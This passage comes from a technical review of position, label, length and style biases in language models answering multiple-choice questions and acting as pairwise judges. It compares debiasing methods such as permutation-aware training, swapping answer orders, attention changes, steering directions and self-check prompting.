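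In practice, raising λ from 1 to 2 lowered Llama's accuracy by only 0.6 to 1.5 points on the three benchmarks. Consistency alone is weak evidence of correctness on hard questions. After PA-GRPO, Llama's consistency on GPQA was 57.2%, but its most common answer was right on only 33.2% of the questions.

The risk is greater when agreement is the only reward. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding the majority answer pushes a model towards the answer it was already most likely to give, right or wrong. *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports this in Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics. Agreement among its replies rose much faster than when the model was trained with the true answers, but accuracy did not improve with it.

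Even so, training on majority answers often works well. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain that unrelated errors mostly cancel because all the questions in a batch change the same weights. The update kept its overall direction when they flipped up to 30% of the correctness labels at random, but lost it when they flipped the same share using a single rule based on reply length.

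Selection bias is an error of the second kind because it pushes the answers to many questions the same way. Rotating the options limits the danger, since a model that always answers "A" picks each content once over four rotations and no content wins a majority. PA-GRPO's fifth order, the reversed list, upsets this balance. It puts the originally last option first, so the same model picks that option twice and every other option once. Reordering also can't remove a shared preference for a kind of content, such as famous names.

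Another solution is to reward the model less for repeating an answer when that answer is wrong. Huang, Huang and colleagues have the model reason and answer, then shuffle the options and ask for a second answer based on the same reasoning. The bonus is 1 if both answers are right, 0.9 if only one is, and 0.3 if the model gives the same wrong answer twice. On MMVU, a set of video questions, this raised accuracy from 60.8% under ordinary GRPO to 65.6%. Accuracy was 64.3% with no bonus for repeating a wrong answer and 62.9% with a bonus of 0.5.

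### What changes inside the model

All of these methods change weights, so they must change some hidden states. They may make the model's choice of content independent of order, or just teach it to output a better letter. None of the studies of PIF, PA-GRPO or the PBM adapter used probes or patching to find out which.

Behavioural tests suggest that PA-GRPO's effect depends partly on the usual layout. In training, the letters always ran from A to D down the list. When the researchers tested the trained Llama with the letters out of order, its accuracy on ARC-Challenge was about 81%, compared with 89.3% in the usual layout. The result was similar whether they moved only the letters or moved each answer together with its letter. A model that chose by content and reliably matched it to any letter should not lose 8 points. However, the researchers did not report the same tests on the untrained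 model, which may already have had this weakness.

*Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) removed the option labels and scored the contents directly. This made three families of vision-language models more consistent, but their answers still depended on order. Better binding would therefore not be enough, so the paper's training targets attention.

Only Huang, Huang and colleagues looked directly inside a trained model, comparing attention maps for one video question. The model trained with ordinary GRPO attended mostly to the general instructions at the start of the prompt. Among the options, it attended most to A, the correct one, but answered "C". The model trained with the shuffled second answer attended more to the options. A single example can't show that training generally has this effect. A stronger test would apply a probe for the chosen content,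 like that of Wong and colleagues, before and after training. If training changed only the final letter, the content the probe identified would still vary with the order of the options.

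## Order bias in models used as judges

An LLM judge is a language model that scores other models' answers or chooses the better of several. In pairwise judging, it reads a question and two answers, then replies "A" or "B". This is a multiple-choice question with two options, so the same statistics apply. If the judge must choose a winner, a pair flips when the judge picks the same place in both orders, and it is then right exactly once. Accuracy averaged over the two orders is therefore

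accuracy = SC + FL / 2,

where SC is again the share of pairs that the judge gets right in both orders, and FL is the flip rate.

Accuracy alone can hide a severe bias. In *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, Llama-3.1-8B judged pairs of replies from MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations with human comparisons of the replies. Its accuracy was 59.6%, but its verdict changed on 74.8% of pairs when the order of the replies was swapped. It was right in both orders on only 22.2% of pairs, below the 25% expected from random guessing.

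The output corrections also apply to models used as judges. With two options, the reversal product covers both possible orders, so it exactly cancels a fixed preference for a letter or position. An internal method can therefore save at most one of the two passes per pair.

### How judging differs from an exam

The two answers a judge compares can each run to hundreds of words and may differ greatly in length. PINE therefore divides attention by an answer's length. In a pilot version without this step, Wang and colleagues found that the model's position bias turned into a length bias.

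Judges may also be allowed to call a tie. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* therefore separates pairs whose winner changes when the order is swapped from pairs that the judge rates equal in only one order. It also counts pairs rated equal in both orders, because a judge that rates most pairs equal will rarely switch winners but will also rarely pick one.

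There is often no agreed correct answer about which reply is better. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* that people unanimously preferred one reply in only 1,132 of 1,814 MT-Bench comparisons. Accuracy on such data means agreement with people. The flip rate can still be used because it doesn't depend on an answer key.

Many judges are commercial models, whose hidden states evaluators cannot read or change. Some interfaces return only a few probabilities. Wang, Zhang and Choi, for example, could get probabilities for only the 20 most probable tokens from OpenAI's interface.

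### How large the bias is

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B between April and June 2025. To measure position bias, Soumik gave each judge 50 pairs of identical answers and calculated

b = (share of pairs where the first answer wins) − (share where the second wins).

A judge that always picks the first answer scores 1, and one with no net preference scores 0. None of the five judges scored above 0.04, which is a net difference of two pairs, and Soumik concludes that position bias is now negligible. But the test is easy because the answers in each pair are identical, and a judge that notices this can call a tie. It doesn't measure whether order affects a choice between different answers.

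Soumik ran each of 400 MT-Bench pairs in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the verdicts disagreed. This added 33 to 69 ties per judge, so order or randomness must have changed at least 8% to 17% of the verdicts. The judges still had little net preference for a position. When they named a winner in the original order, they chose the first answer 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 52% for people. A score like b cannot detect this combination of a moderate flip rate and a small positional skew.

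Soumik used the same kind of score for style. Each pair had the same content in plain prose and in markdown, with formatting such as headings and lists. The judges saw each pair in both orders. The preference for markdown was 0.10 for GPT-4o, 0.40 for Llama, 0.68 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini Flash and 0.76 for Gemini Pro. On 30 of these pairs, two people chose markdown 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Style matters to these judges, but the comparison with 0.04 exaggerates the difference, because the style pairs, unlike the identical pairs, contain a visible difference.

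Wang, Zhang and Choi measured how much a judge's preference shifts when the two answers swap order. The judges had to name a winner. The researchers scored the preference for one answer from 0 to 1 and took the difference between the two orders. The table shows the average difference and the average squared difference, which gives more weight to large shifts.

| Judge, benchmark | Average shift, reasoning first | Average shift, direct answer | Squared shift, reasoning first | Squared shift, direct answer |
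|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 0.086 | 0.087 | 0.083 | 0.037 |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 0.108 | 0.132 | 0.100 | 0.056 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | 0.357 | 0.329 | 0.193 | 0.154 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench | 0.312 | 0.355 | 0.174 | 0.172 |

Order shifted Llama's preferences about three to four times as much as GPT-4o's. Having GPT-4o reason before judging had little effect on its average shift on RewardBench but changed how the shifts were distributed. With reasoning, order seems to have completely reversed about 8% of its verdicts and left the rest unchanged, since the two measures are nearly equal, as they would be if every shift were either 0 or 1. Without reasoning, a similar average came from many smaller shifts. Allowing ties made Llama more sensitive to order. With reasoning on RewardBench, its average shift rose from 0.357 to 0.683, while GPT-4o's stayed at 0.085.

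Other judges show much larger effects than Soumik's five. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3 on four sets of human preferences. On average, it chose the better answer 54.5% of the time when that answer came first and 89.0% when it came second. For DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, the figures were 70% and 81%. The model without long reasoning had the larger bias, although the researchers conclude that reasoning models favour later answers. Instructing judges to pay equal attention to every position did not help, and on one of the datasets the gap averaged over five judges rose from 4 points to 6.

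Newer models are not reliably less biased. In *BayesJudge* (2026), models compared summaries in both orders. When Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same place both times, it chose the second in 794 of 795 cases. The second place accounted for 68 of 106 such cases for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 273 of 300 for GPT-4o-mini. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), however, the first answer won most of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on 21 of 29 questions. The favoured place may therefore depend on the task or prompt as well as the model. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that order matters most when the two answers are close in quality, which matches the pattern in exam questions.

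A judge can also favour a label. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Your LLM Judge may be biased*, asked Llama 2 7B whether film reviews were positive or negative. They changed the labels and the order separately, and found that the model preferred "B" wherever it appeared. With "(A) Negative" and "(B) Positive", the model classified 100% of positive reviews correctly but only 15% of negative ones. Relabelling the options "N" and "P" changed these figures to 75% and 96%. The new letters were the initials of the answers, which may also have helped the model match labels to content.

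### Swapping the order and calling a tie

The most common remedy is to show the judge the two answers in both orders, keep the verdict if it is the same each time, and record a tie otherwise. Soumik tested this on MT-Bench and on 200 pairs from LLMBar, an adversarial set in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing. The table shows percent agreement with the reference verdicts.

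| Judge | MT-Bench, one order | MT-Bench, both orders | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 83.5 | 76.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 74.0 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 73.4 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 66.5 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 80.0 | 78.5 |

On LLMBar, every judge did worse, and the losses for Gemini Pro, GPT-4o and Llama were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Soumik explains that ties replaced correct verdicts. The scoring rule makes this unavoidable, because every LLMBar pair has a winner and Soumik therefore counts every tie as wrong. A pair that the judge gets right in only one order becomes an error, and a pair that it gets wrong in both orders remains one. The new score is SC, which can't be higher than the accuracy in either order, apart from random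 variation between runs.

The loss thus mainly measures how much the judge depends on order. If GPT-4o never called a tie and was equally accurate in both orders, a loss of 11.1 points would mean that about 22% of its verdicts flipped. The discarded verdicts were right only because the answers were in a favourable order. If a tie earned half a point, the expected score would be SC + FL/2, the same as the average accuracy before the swap. Swapping is still a poor choice when an evaluator needs a winner for every pair.

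MT-Bench has the opposite problem, because it rewards extra ties. The reference verdict was a tie for 24% of pairs, but four of the judges called ties on only 3% or 4% when they saw each pair in a single order. Claude already called ties on 24%, and it gained only 0.8 points from swapping. Only Gemini Flash's gain was significant, and some of it may have come from calling more ties, whether or not the judge became less biased.

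Asking the judge to reason step by step, with the answers shown in only one order, worked better on LLMBar. It raised Claude's score from 74.0% to 87.0% and didn't lower any judge's score. Combining step-by-step reasoning, a scoring rubric and swapping the answer order gave the best MT-Bench result, 71.0% for Gemini Flash, but reduced Llama's score on LLMBar from 66.5% to 53.5%. Swapping also left style bias almost unchanged, since each answer keeps its formatting when it changes position.

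### Averaging before deciding

Averaging a judge's probabilities over both answer orders can settle many pairs that would be ties if only its verdicts were compared. Suppose the judge gives one answer a probability of 90% in the first order and 40% in the second. The two verdicts disagree, which would produce a tie, but the average is 65%, so that answer wins.

Wang, Zhang and Choi compared these procedures with judges that reasoned before giving a verdict and could call a tie. For Llama-3.1-8B, averaging first raised accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1% on RewardBench and from 57.5% to 78.1% on MT-Bench. GPT-4o gained 0.3 and 0.4 points. The researchers gave half a point for a tie, so the improvement doesn't come from the rule that penalised swapping on LLMBar. Llama's probabilities evidently contained useful information even when its two verdicts disagreed.

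This method requires access to the probabilities, and reasoning can make them less informative by pushing them towards 0 or 1. When the judges had to name a winner, GPT-4o's score on RewardBench fell from 90.5% to 88.6% with reasoning, while Llama's rose from 68.6% to 74.2%.

An evaluator can also have the judge score each answer in a separate prompt, so the order of the pair doesn't matter. Llama reached 79.3% on RewardBench this way, better than any of its pairwise results, but GPT-4o did better with pairs. Separate scoring can introduce a different position bias if the prompt lists the possible scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that judges tend to pick scores at certain positions in a rubric, and that listing the scores in a few random orders reduces the resulting error for most models.

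### Changing the judge's attention

PINE, which lets the two answers attend to each other, gives the same verdict whichever answer comes first. The table shows percentage accuracy on the reasoning questions in RewardBench, with the average of the first two columns added for comparison.

| Judge | Better answer first | Better answer second | Average of the two | Shuffled | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
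| Llama-3-8B | 80.3 | 66.0 | 73.2 | 65.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 87.8 | 80.3 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 87.6 |
| Qwen-1.5-4B | 42.8 | 62.3 | 52.6 | 54.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen-1.5-72B | 83.0 | 68.7 | 75.9 | 68.2 | 69.0 |
| Qwen-1.5-110B | 90.0 | 73.0 | 81.5 | 78.0 | 86.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 93.7 | 76.0 | 84.9 | 85.5 | 91.3 |

Wang and colleagues compare PINE with the shuffled condition and report gains of 8 to 10 points in most cases. The shuffled baseline is oddly low for three of these models. If each pair appears in one of the two orders at random, accuracy should be close to the average of the two fixed orders, but for these three it is lower than in either order. Measured against that average, the gain almost disappears for Llama-3-8B and is about 3.5 points for Llama-3-70B, while Qwen-1.5-72B loses about 7 points. The other three models still gain substantially. On RewardBench as a whole, PINE's gains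 over the shuffled condition are mostly 1 to 3 points.

PINE takes extra time to run, so it is no faster than asking in both orders. On the reasoning questions, it was 73.4% accurate with Llama-3-8B, compared with 69.0% for a permutation method.

Parallel Context Windows masks attention between the two answers and gives them the same positions, much like set-based prompting. It worked badly, scoring 56.5% with Llama-3-8B. A mask that works for short options may therefore be unsuitable for judging long solutions, at least without retraining.

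### Training on both orders

PA-GRPO uses much the same rewards for judges as for models answering exam questions, but a judge's reply gets the consistency reward for agreeing with its counterpart in the other order rather than with a majority. A judge can still raise its reward by giving the same wrong verdict in both orders, though it gets more if both verdicts are right. The training data were human preferences from Chatbot Arena, limited to pairs on which Llama-3.1-8B had changed its verdict.

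The table gives the percentage of answer pairs that the model judges correctly in both orders. JudgeBench uses pairs in which one answer is objectively better, and PreferenceBench includes written criteria for each comparison. PriDe, CalibraEval and UniBias need no training. The first two work on the model's output, and UniBias works inside the model.

| Judge, benchmark | Unmodified | PriDe | CalibraEval | UniBias | Ordinary GRPO | PA-GRPO |
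|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench | 22.2 | 38.9 | 33.4 | 48.2 | 65.4 | 71.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, JudgeBench | 6.1 | 7.2 | 7.1 | 10.9 | 28.2 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PreferenceBench | 22.1 | 66.2 | 42.7 | 62.5 | 76.3 | 79.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | 26.2 | 41.5 | 27.8 | 50.6 | 61.5 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, MT-Bench | 49.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 43.4 | 69.3 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, JudgeBench | 16.5 | 29.8 | 31.3 | 14.9 | 34.8 | 45.3 |
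| Qwen3-8B, PreferenceBench | 67.4 | 69.7 | 70.1 | 53.5 | 76.2 | 83.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, RewardBench | 66.2 | 68.7 | 69.5 | 39.5 | 80.2 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, MT-Bench | 70.3 | 72.1 | 71.2 | 71.1 | 73.7 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, JudgeBench | 29.7 | 33.1 | 28.9 | 32.5 | 45.1 | 43.4 |

PA-GRPO did best in nine of these ten rows, but ordinary GRPO accounts for most of the improvement, as it did on exam questions. Reasoning first also helped the unmodified Llama, raising the share of MT-Bench pairs it judged correctly in both orders from 22.2% to 58.0%. The model trained with PA-GRPO reached 69.3% without reasoning, so training achieved more than reasoning alone.

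Some of the paper's figures contradict each other. For Llama with PA-GRPO on JudgeBench, the reported accuracy is 57.1%, but accuracy cannot exceed SC + FL/2, which is 53.3%. Small differences on that benchmark are therefore weak evidence.

The trained Llama also remained sensitive to order. On JudgeBench, it kept its verdict for 79.0% of pairs when only the labels changed, but for 45.5% when only the order changed. On PreferenceBench, changing the labels did slightly more harm than changing the order.

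### Internal methods on judging tasks

UniBias and PINE have both been tested on pairwise judging, with mixed results. UniBias improved Llama-3.1-8B's results on all four benchmarks but worsened Qwen3-8B's on all four, so a developer would have to test it on each judge. SteerFair, Bias Node Pruning and the QK-score were tested on questions with an answer key, not on pairwise judging, so their value for judges is unknown. To measure it, a study would need to compare them with averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders of the answers.

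## Judges' biases towards style, length and authority

A judge may also prefer an answer because it is long, neatly formatted or full of citations. These features are part of the answer's text and move with it when the answers swap places, like the markdown in Soumik's tests, so the preference is not selection bias. A judge that always picks the answer with more citations has a flip rate of zero, and averaging over both orders doesn't change its preference. Methods that hide the order from the model, such as PINE, can't remove the preference either. It can also appear when a judge scores one answer at a time.

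Measuring these biases requires a different comparison. Researchers change an answer's style and keep its content the same, instead of moving the answer.

### Bias directions inside a judge

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) altered answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks in these ways, using a favourable and an unfavourable version of each of seven cues. Seven judges scored each answer from 1 to 10. The table shows how the cues affected the scores of Llama-3.1-8B, which gave the unaltered answers an average of 5.84.

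| Cue | Favourable version | Change in score | Unfavourable version | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | "GPT-4:" before the answer | +0.01 | "GPT-2:" before the answer | −0.38 |
| Length | A few extra phrases | +0.16 | Shorter wording | −0.60 |
| Majority opinion | Note that most reviewers liked it | −0.46 | Note that most reviewers disliked it | −1.56 |
| Authority | An invented reference | +0.02 | "Citation needed" after its claims | −0.79 |
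| Tone | Scholarly wording | +0.17 | Emotional wording | −0.07 |
| Revision | Note that experts had polished it | +0.77 | Note that nobody had reviewed it | −0.57 |
| Author's identity | Note naming an LGBTQ+ advocate | −0.19 | Note naming a known extremist | −0.94 |

Unfavourable cues lowered the average score given by every judge, by between 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) and 0.94 points (Qwen3-14B). Favourable cues changed scores much less, and praise from other reviewers lowered the scores Llama gave.

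Some of these notes might count as evidence about an answer, since a careful reader could reasonably trust a claim less after reading that no source supports it. Xu, Li and colleagues therefore had students compare the altered and unaltered answers for six of the cues. The students rated them as about equally good, so the judges reacted to these cues more strongly than people did. However, the prompts printed in the paper contain the answer but not the question. If the judges saw no question, they may have relied on the cues more than they would in normal use.

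To find out how a cue acts inside a judge, the researchers recorded hidden states in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B at the last token before the score. They kept only the pairs in which the cue had moved the score by at least two points in the expected direction. For each pair, they calculated the difference

Δh = h_altered − h_unaltered.

They then estimated the cue's direction in six ways. Three summarise the differences by their average, their geometric median (which outliers affect less) or their first principal component. The other three train a linear classifier to separate the hidden states of unaltered answers from the altered states furthest from the normal range. Directions within each group were nearly parallel, with cosine similarities of at least 0.91. Similarities between the groups were 0.55 to 0.65, so the two approaches find related but different directions. The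 average difference has a definite sign, unlike the principal components in SteerFair.

Xu, Li and colleagues conclude that each cue's effect occupies three to five dimensions rather than one. In layer 25 of Llama's 32, the first principal component accounts for 39% to 47% of the variation in the differences, depending on the cue, and the first five account for 84% to 89%.

Adding a cue's direction to Llama's hidden state while the model scored an unaltered answer shifted the score as the cue itself would, which is evidence that the direction affects scoring. The shift was 6 to 11 times as large as with random directions of the same length, so the effect depends on the direction and not only on the size of the change. Another cue's direction had 40% to 50% of the effect of the matching one, but about three to four times the effect of a random direction. If every direction only lowered the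 score, swapping them would have made little difference. The directions therefore seem to share one part and to have another that is specific to each cue.

Subtracting the direction when the judge reads an altered answer should restore the original score. Subtraction removed 52% to 62% of the shift in the distribution of scores, and 45% to 54% on pairs that the researchers had not used to estimate the direction. The paper describes this result as near the baseline, which is too strong because roughly half of the shift remained. When a language model instead rewrote the answer to remove the cue, the shift fell by only 9% to 15%.

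These figures cover three unfavourable cues in Llama-3.1-8B and include only answers that had lost at least two points. They don't measure how subtraction would affect scores that were already fair, and Gupta and colleagues' results on misleading cues show that steering can damage correct answers. Xu, Li and colleagues call steering a causal probe and don't propose it as a remedy. Their study doesn't cover position bias, because the judges scored one answer at a time.

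### Predicting unfair scores

An evaluator could also use the directions to flag doubtful scores without changing the model. Xu, Li and colleagues measured how far each hidden state extends along the bias directions at every layer, then trained a logistic regression on these measurements to predict whether a cue would lower an answer's score by at least one point.

The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen lowered score as more suspect than a randomly chosen fair one. Guessing gives 0.5. On three benchmarks that were not in the training data, the regression reached an AUC of 0.82. GPT-4o-mini, which read only the text and predicted whether a judge would mark it down, reached about 0.63. A more complex predictor scored 0.90 on familiar benchmarks, against the regression's 0.87, but fell to 0.75 on the new ones.

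The comparison with GPT-4o-mini favours the hidden states, because the regression learned from thousands of examples and GPT-4o-mini saw none. A text classifier trained on the same examples would be a fairer baseline. The regression was also tested on new benchmarks with the same cues it had seen in training. Some of its success may come from recognising which cue is present, since a note about other reviewers counts against an answer far more than emotional wording does. It is therefore unknown whether the method can detect an unfamiliar bias.

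### Why comparisons alone cannot separate quality from length

In these experiments, the researchers knew that the altered answer had the same content as the original, but an evaluator comparing ordinary answers can't assume this. Longer answers are often better because they contain more information, so a judge that prefers them may be right.

No number of comparisons can settle the matter, as Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove. Their model gives the probability that a judge prefers answer a, shown first, to answer b:

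P(a wins) = σ(θ_a − θ_b + c(x_a − x_b) + κ).

Here θ is an answer's quality, x is a feature such as length, c is the judge's preference for that feature, and κ is its preference for whichever answer comes first. The function σ turns the sum into a probability. When the evaluator reverses the order, κ favours b instead of a, so comparing the two orders reveals the size of κ. The length term favours the longer answer in both orders.

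Suppose that x is 1 for long answers and 0 for short ones, and that κ is 0. The table gives two possible explanations of the same judge's verdicts.

| Answer | Length | Quality if c = 0 | Quality if c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Long | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Q | Short | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| R | Long | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| S | Short | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If the judge does not favor length, P is better than Q by 0.4. If c is 1, P is worse than Q by 0.6 but gains 1 for its length, so it still leads by 0.4. Either way, P beats Q about 60% of the time. The two explanations also predict the same win rates for every other pair, but P is the best answer under the first and Q is the best under the second.

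For any set of answers and any δ, adding δx to each answer's quality and subtracting δ from c leaves every probability unchanged. Xu, Zeng and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of real verdicts. When they changed c and refitted the qualities, the model fitted the verdicts exactly as well as before, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

Statistical software will still return a value for c if the analyst adds a prior, an assumption about which values are likely. The usual prior treats quality as unrelated to length, so the method attributes most of the average gap between long and short answers to the judge's preference for length. In the first quality column of the table, the long answers average 2.5 and the short ones 1.8, so a method with a weak prior on c would set c to about 0.7 and rank Q first. This value of c is correct only if long answers are no better on average than short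 ones, which cannot be determined from the comparisons.

When the assumption holds, the correction works well. Xu, Zeng and colleagues made sets of 30 answers, five of them fully correct, and added empty elaborations to some answers regardless of quality. The correction raised the share of the five correct answers ranked in the top five from 50% to 82% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 56% to 76% for GPT-4o-mini. A majority vote over both orders did not help, leaving the average for five biased judges at 61%. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 ranked all five correct answers in the top five without the correction, although Opus was tested on only one set.

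On real summaries from the SummEval dataset, where people tended to score longer summaries higher, the same correction reduced the share of top summaries identified from 52% to 43%. In simulations, the correction began to do harm once the correlation between quality and length reached about 0.45, though this threshold ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 in other set-ups.

### Two ways around the limit

An evaluator can test whether a correction is safe by collecting a few trusted verdicts from people or a stronger judge. The evaluator then applies the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with those verdicts at least as well as the original ranking. Xu, Zeng and colleagues simulated 6,000 such decisions for each number of trusted verdicts. The test wrongly approved the correction twice with five verdicts and never with ten or more. However, the experiment included too few separate sets of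 answers to rule out an error rate of up to 6% even with ten or more verdicts.

The test is cautious, so it misses many useful corrections. With 40 trusted verdicts, it approved the correction in only 59% of the cases where length was unrelated to quality. This raised the average share of top answers found from 61% to 76%, compared with 85% from always applying the correction.

The second solution changes what the judge compares. The evaluator writes each answer in a long and a short version with the same content, and the model gives both versions the same quality. When the judge compares them, the quality terms cancel:

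P(long version wins) = σ(c(x_long − x_short) + κ).

Showing the pair in both orders then separates c from κ. In the example, a short version of P would show directly how much of P's lead comes from its length. Verdicts on 40 such pairs, together with comparisons between different answers, gave strong evidence about c, but gave none when the analysis treated the two versions in each pair as unrelated answers.

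Cyclic orderings follow the same principle, so corrections for order bias can work without an answer key. *Inside the Unfair Judge* also uses matched versions in its experiments. They are needed even with access to hidden states, because a direction computed from ordinary long and short answers would reflect quality as well as length.

Matched versions are practical only when the evaluator can change the feature without changing the answer's quality. It is easy to do this with a note about other reviewers, but harder with length, because a shorter version may leave out something useful.

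### Training a judge against the cues

A developer can also use matched versions as training data. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark that covers 12 types of bias. It is built from pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. For biases towards style, a language model removed the feature from the better answer and added it to the worse one. Another model then discarded pairs whose better answer had changed.

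The bias sensitivity rate (BSR) measures how often the change misleads a judge:

BSR = (verdicts right before the change but wrong after it) / (verdicts right before the change).

Among 18 judges, the overall rate ranged from 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42.4% for Prometheus-7B, a model trained specifically to judge. The rate for length bias alone was 11.2% for Claude, 30.5% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 66.0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

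The BSR counts changes in only one direction, so it also rises when a judge's verdicts are unstable for reasons other than bias. Claude changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right. Much of Claude's 10.2% BSR may reflect unstable verdicts on close decisions rather than a consistent bias towards the cue.

To reduce the bias, Zhou, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o write plausible but flawed answers that emphasised features such as length or citations. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B to imitate GPT-4o's reasoning about a few examples, then used GRPO to reward it for correct verdicts. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last four columns show agreement with the reference verdicts on general judging benchmarks.

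| Qwen2.5-7B judge | BSR | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, altered pairs | RewardBench | JudgeBench | RMB | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.9 | 71.8 | 61.4 | 68.3 | 37.1 | 59.3 | 45.8 |
| Trained without bias examples | 20.7 | 73.1 | 64.9 | 80.4 | 53.4 | 61.6 | 61.8 |
| Trained with bias examples | 10.8 | 72.1 | 77.4 | 79.7 | 49.7 | 60.7 | 59.3 |

Ordinary preference training lowered the BSR by 6 points, and the bias examples lowered it by another 10. But the judge trained on the bias examples did slightly worse than the ordinarily trained judge on all four general benchmarks.

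It was also more accurate on the altered pairs than on the original ones, whereas an unbiased judge should do about equally well on both. The likely reason is that the suspicious feature belongs to the worse answer in most of the altered pairs. The judge may have learned to count citations or polished formatting against an answer, which would be a new bias in the opposite direction. This could also explain the small losses on the general benchmarks, where such features sometimes accompany better answers.

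### Asking the judge to check itself

Capable judges may be able to correct themselves without training. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests two ways of prompting them. The first warns the judge about a particular bias before it decides, which takes one model call. In the second, the judge decides, reasons about whether that bias influenced its verdict, and then decides again, which takes three calls.

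For the biases towards authority, confidence and formatting, they used a language model to make wrong answers more impressive and right answers plainer. In one pair, the right answer is that nothing in particular happens if a phone charges past 100%, and the wrong answer is that the phone dies, with a citation to an invented paper.

Each table cell gives the result in percent without help, with the warning and with the self-check. The figures measure accuracy, except for position, where they measure how often the verdict stays the same when the answers swap places.

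| Bias | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 94.0 / 95.2 / 98.6 | 95.0 / 94.4 / 95.8 | 76.4 / 75.4 / 91.6 |
| Authority | 78.8 / 90.6 / 84.4 | 71.2 / 82.8 / 82.4 | 51.0 / 74.8 / 65.6 |
| Confidence | 99.0 / 99.0 / 99.4 | 92.4 / 96.0 / 96.2 | 92.8 / 96.4 / 96.2 |
| Formatting | 97.6 / 96.8 / 98.4 | 95.2 / 94.6 / 97.2 | 91.2 / 90.8 / 95.6 |
| Position | 87.4 / 85.6 / 91.8 | 80.0 / 83.9 / 78.2 | 83.7 / 86.4 / 87.8 |

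Across these five biases and two others, the self-check improved 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias, all except position bias in gpt-oss-120b. The warning made Claude less consistent across the two orders but the other two judges more consistent, so the earlier failures of fairness instructions don't generalize to every model.

The warning worked better for authority. Claude got 106 of the authority pairs wrong without help. The warning corrected 62 of them and the self-check corrected 28. A judge that has already made a choice can often justify it with a reason unrelated to the bias. For example, one question asked what link Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism had confirmed. In its self-check, Claude noted that the paper was fraudulent but accepted the answer that cited it because that answer addressed the question more directly.

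The self-check also worked better when the prompt named the bias. Claude's accuracy on the length pairs was 98.6% when the prompt named length and 94.8% when it asked Claude to look for "any systematic bias". On the authority pairs, the corresponding figures were 84.4% and 80.8%. These two results don't support Yin, Wu and colleagues' conclusion that a general check is nearly as effective. The length result suggests that the gain there comes from more than a second chance to reason, since the general check offers that too. Giving the judge definitions of all seven biases, without saying which one applied, kept most of the gain on length and all of it on authority. An evaluator who doesn't know which bias to expect could use that version.

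RBD-8B, an external checker trained to detect four kinds of bias, was less dependable. It lowered accuracy in five of the nine tests on authority, confidence and formatting, which were not in its training data.

The results of self-checking and training are not directly comparable, because the studies used different answers, measures and judges. Self-checking reduced Gemma's errors on the length pairs from 23.6% to 8.4%, but it reduced Claude's errors on the authority pairs only from 21.2% to 15.6%. Adding bias examples to the 7-billion-parameter judge's training roughly halved its BSR. Self-checking works on closed models and needs no training data, but it triples the number of calls, whereas a trained judge needs only one. It is untested whether a model as small as Qwen2.5-7B could check itself as well as these larger judges.

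Both studies also make it hard to tell whether a judge has overcorrected. In the authority pairs, the wrong answer always has the citation, so a judge that distrusted every citation would get a perfect score. A better test would put the citation on the right answer in half the pairs.
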